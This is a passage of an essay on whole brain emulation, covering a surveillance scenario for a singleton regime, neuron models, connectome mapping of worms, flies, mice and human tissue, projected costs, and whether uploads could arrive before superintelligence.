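A singleton might be a tyranny. Bostrom acknowledges that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent, and he treats whether anyone should try to create a singleton now as a separate question. Shulman describes how such a regime might stay in power by staffing its army and police with copies of one loyal official, assigning a copy to watch every resident, and replacing each copy before it began to have doubts. A liberal democracy could use the same methods to defend its constitution, but if the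 official were cruel, no foreign power would oppose him and no new generation of officers would think differently. Human pursuits such as choral singing would be safe only as long as he liked them.

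## Whether a human brain could be emulated, and how soon

The futures that Hanson, Bostrom and Shulman describe all depend on somebody making a working upload. To help people control dangerous AI, uploads would also have to arrive early enough. Nobody has built the robots that gradual replacement would need, so most of the evidence about timing concerns the scan-and-copy route.

### What an emulation needs

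An emulation needs a map of the brain's wiring, rules for how each type of cell and connection behaves, and a computer that can run the model. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the idea in a 2008 roadmap. Zanichelli and colleagues report that its estimates of the computing power needed for a human brain ran from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on how much biological detail a faithful copy requires. El Capitan, a recent supercomputer, performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸. It could run more than a thousand brains by the lowest estimate, but by the highest, one brain would need more than 500 billion such machines.

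The amount of detail matters so much because neuron models vary enormously in complexity. One of the simplest, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, treats a neuron as a circuit whose voltage *u* follows the equation

τ d*u*/d*t* = −(*u* − *u*₀) + *RI*

Here *I* is the incoming current, *R* the cell membrane's resistance, *u*₀ the resting voltage, and τ a measure of how slowly the voltage leaks away. When the voltage *u* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and *u* resets. This model takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond of brain time. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the sodium and potassium flowing through the membrane, can take more than a thousand.

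A model also needs rules for learning. Signals pass between neurons in milliseconds, but connections strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and the brain grows and prunes them over days and weeks. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* describes the fast processes as fairly well understood and the slow ones as the critical uncertainty. Methods detailed enough to show individual connections destroy the tissue, so nobody can watch the same connection change over a week. Nobody knows how many laboratory measurements of these changes researchers would need, but the memo estimates that a million would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

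Most models leave out the slow changes, so an emulation based on one might behave plausibly for a few minutes but could not form lasting memories. If Rosa uploaded herself when her granddaughter was four, hoping to watch her grow up, she might recognise the girl at every visit but be astonished each time that she was older than four.

### The worm

Nobody has fully emulated even a worm. *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, or 300 by Zanichelli and colleagues' count. Researchers published a map of its wiring in 1986, pieced together from several worms after about 15 years of tracing neurons by hand on printed photographs.

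Forty years later, the best models reproduce a few of the worm's behaviours. BAAIWorm, which a Chinese group introduced in 2024, models 136 of the worm's neurons in detail. It moves a simulated body in a realistic zigzag towards an attractive chemical, but it cannot learn.

The worm's wiring map leaves out much of how its neurons affect one another. In 2023 researchers activated its neurons with light and measured how others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they aren't directly connected to. The wiring also varies, and as many as 40 to 50 percent of the connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

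Critics of brain emulation often cite the worm as a reason for doubt. Schons replies in *Building Brains on a Computer* that small animals can be harder to study than large ones. A crawling worm twists its body into loops and swings its head so fast that software loses track of the neurons. The best recordings capture about half of the worm's neurons when researchers hold it still, and less than a third when it moves freely.

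This is a good explanation of why emulating the worm has taken so long, but it is not very encouraging for human emulation. Researchers can record only hundreds of individual neurons at a time in a human brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect that complete recordings will never be possible. To emulate a human brain, researchers would therefore have to infer most of what the cells do from their structure and chemistry. Some evidence suggests that this can work. In mouse cortex, for example, the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength.

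### The fruit fly

In 2024 researchers published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software did most of the tracing, and people spent 33 person-years correcting it.

A group at Berkeley then built a model from this map, using leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. They based the relative strength of each connection on its number of synapses. They adjusted only one number, the overall strength of all the connections, so that a strong sugar signal produced the right response in a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. The model made 164 predictions about feeding and grooming, and the results of experiments on real flies matched 91 percent of them.

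That is a remarkable result for a model with one adjustable number, and the best evidence so far that wiring alone can reveal a good deal about behaviour. But the model's neurons, unlike those in a living brain, stayed silent unless stimulated, and the virtual fly did not fly, court or learn.

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems (2026) released a video of a virtual fly whose simulated brain appeared to control a simulated body. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, called the fly "a real uploaded animal", according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026). The company presents uploading as an alternative to a future in which a few laboratories build opaque AI systems and everyone else hopes the systems are aligned.

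Neuroscientists were sceptical. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that the company at first offered no data or write-up, and that its fly seemed to lack a nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, which carries commands from a real fly's brain to its legs. Something else must have turned the virtual brain's output into steps, so the walking is poor evidence of a successful upload. The company later explained that it had combined existing models of the fly. Carboncopies, a foundation that supports emulation research, responded by calling for agreed definitions and tests of success.

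Six months later, the release of a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons, set off a craze among programmers, who made it run Doom and play Super Mario 64, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. A video also showed a virtual fly playing Beat Saber, a game in which players slash at blocks in time to music. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) reports that the fly's creator had trained it on one song, that it could not play others, and that it made little use of what it saw. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could examine did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The map is still a real advance, and it includes the nerve cord that Eon's fly lacked.

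### Mouse and human tissue

The largest piece of mouse brain that researchers have mapped in this detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, in a map published in 2025. It contains about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a fly's whole brain, and 523 million synapses. The team also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons in the living animal, so they could compare what cells did with how they were connected. But a cubic millimetre is about one five-hundredth of a mouse's brain, and people had fully checked the mapping of only about 1,700 neurons.

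A similar piece of human cortex, which surgeons removed while treating epilepsy, yielded about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses. The first release in 2024 included 104 fully checked cells.

Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain already exist, but they don't emulate any particular person's brain. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons at 1/120 of normal speed, using about 14,000 graphics processors, the chips that also run most AI. They guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, but the scan was far too coarse to show individual cells. The model might therefore share the rough layout of his brain, but it had none of the fine detail that would hold his memories.

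### From a fly to a person

A human brain has about 614,000 times as many neurons as a fly's (86 billion divided by 140,000). To estimate the data needed to map a human brain, suppose a microscope records the tissue in cubes 10 nanometres across, using two bytes per cube. Each cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ cubes, so it would take two petabytes.

| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
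| Brain volume in cubic millimetres | 0.04 | 500 | 1.2 million |
| Raw images | 80 terabytes | 1 exabyte (a million terabytes) | 2.4 zettabytes (2.4 billion terabytes) |
| Cost of the map at $100 a neuron | $14 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Cost of the map at $1 a neuron | $140,000 | $70 million | $86 billion |

Zanichelli and colleagues put the world's digital storage in 2025 at 16 zettabytes, and the images of one human brain would fill about 15 percent of it. Researchers have already compressed such images 128-fold while keeping them good enough for tracing neurons. The same compression would reduce the images of a whole brain to about 19 exabytes, which a few very large data centres might hold.

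Cost is a bigger obstacle, but it has been falling quickly. Mapping the worm cost about $16,500 a neuron in today's money, compared with roughly $100 a neuron in recent work on young zebrafish. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost heading towards $1 by 2030. Mammals may lag behind because their neurons are larger and more tangled. Correcting the local branches of one difficult mouse neuron has taken about 40 hours of human work.

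Wellcome's 2023 report *Scaling connectomics* examined what a complete map of a mouse brain would take. According to Schons, it estimated $200 million to $300 million for imaging and another $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 a neuron, for people to correct the tracing. He now thinks $100 million and about five years would be enough for the whole map.

He bases this on three advances. Researchers can swell brain tissue to twenty times its normal size, so that cheaper light microscopes can show the connections. They can also label neurons with combinations of proteins that give each one a distinct colour. Google's AI system PATHFINDER does much of the checking.

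His estimate comes to about $1.40 a neuron. At that price, a human map would cost about $120 billion, which is less than the hundreds of billions now going into AI. But nobody has yet mapped a mouse brain, and researchers have never tried the swelling technique on anything close to a whole human brain.

Computing power is less of an obstacle than data. Schons estimates that a human model made of the simplest neurons would need about 20,000 GPUs. The memo on the AI transition gives 10,000 to 40,000 for a more detailed model, mainly because the chips must hold the state of every connection in memory. AI companies already run larger clusters. Under the forecast the memo uses, 1 percent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 20 such uploads if the necessary brain data existed.

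### Whether preserved tissue holds memories

Uploading a particular person would require capturing her memories, which a scan could do only if they survive in dead tissue. Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead* reports on a survey of 312 neuroscientists published in *PLOS One*. About 70 percent agreed that the brain keeps long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of its connections. But the median respondent put the chance of extracting such memories from a preserved brain at only about 40 percent, and gave a similar chance that a successful emulation could be made from one.

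Many of the doubters seem to have thought that structure alone is not enough. Their main criticism, according to *How likely is brain preservation to work?*, was that researchers would also need recordings of the particular brain's activity.

Patients who recover after surgeons cool their brains are some evidence against this, because their recovery suggests that long-term memories don't depend on continuous activity. But these patients kept all of their brain chemistry, whereas a scan would have to record whichever parts of it matter. Carboncopies helps run a journal club linked to a $100,000 prize for the first real demonstration of decoding a non-trivial memory from a static brain map. Success, even in a fly, would be stronger evidence than another survey.

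The median survey respondent expected an emulation of the worm around 2045, of a mouse around 2065 and of a human around 2125. Schons thinks a human emulation will probably arrive in the next few decades. Eon Systems says it wants to emulate a mouse brain within two years, a plan that *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* calls ambitious.

I would not put much weight on a date as distant as 2125, because the Stanford experts who doubted Kurzweil were far too pessimistic about AI. But his forecasts about the brain were too optimistic, and the worm shows that progress can be slow for decades after a map is finished.

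### Copying a bird or building an airliner

Yudkowsky's comparison between enlarging a living bird and building a Boeing 747 was about improving brains, but it also suggests that AI will arrive before uploads. Engineers who understand lift can use any materials and shapes that work, without matching a particular bird. AI has developed in much the same way. Schons himself compares today's language models to aeroplanes, which fly with jet engines and metal frames instead of muscles and feathers.

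Hanson compares emulating a brain to moving software to a new computer, which suggests that copying a brain can be easier than understanding it. He is probably right that an emulation needs no general theory of intelligence, but it would still require a great deal of cell biology, which AI developers have been able to ignore. A programmer who moves software has to know exactly what each instruction does. In a brain, the equivalent of the instructions is the behaviour of cells and synapses, and researchers still don't know many of the rules by which these change.

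Yudkowsky's comparison is less helpful for deciding whether emulation is worth pursuing, because an AI built another way, however capable, would not meet the goal of someone who wants emulation to preserve a particular person.

### Whether uploads could arrive before superintelligence

Emulation is moving much more slowly than AI. METR's time horizon for AI models, now up to 27 hours, is doubling about every 3.6 months. Schons's plan for mapping a mouse brain would take about five years. At that pace, AI's time horizon would double nearly 17 times before the map was finished.

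Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. They think faithful emulations of animals with under a million neurons, such as flies and bees, could be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. The memo's author expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, within 20 years and probably within five to ten, and finds it very unlikely that anyone will have scanned a human brain by then.

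AI could shorten the wait by doing more of the mapping. Experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron they checked in the human sample. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people. PATHFINDER's developers report that it makes checking 84 times faster on high-quality images of mouse tissue. If it did as well on human tissue, 1.8 million people could finish in a year. That is still far too many, but another improvement of the same size would reduce the number to about 21,000.

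More capable AI might remove the need for human checking and design better experiments. It could not speed up the chemistry nearly as much, because technicians would still have to preserve, swell, stain and photograph the tissue, and the chemical preparation alone takes several weeks. The memo estimates that scanning a human brain in one year would require about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. Researchers would also want to test the whole process on mice first, because scanning destroys the brain and they could not go back for a detail they had missed.

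The memo estimates that, even with superintelligent help, the work would take about six months if everything went right the first time, and more realistically over a year. Its author doubts that a superintelligence could avoid these steps by scanning a living brain, as Kurzweil hopes nanobots will, but admits to not having examined the alternatives very hard. This makes the estimate less certain than the arithmetic suggests. It is also hard to see how uploads could come before superintelligence unless governments halted AI development or progress in AI stalled for other reasons.

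A delay of a year or two would hardly matter to someone who wanted to upload to live for centuries. But uploads that arrived after superintelligence would be too late to help decide its values, and people still waiting to be scanned would depend on it caring about them.
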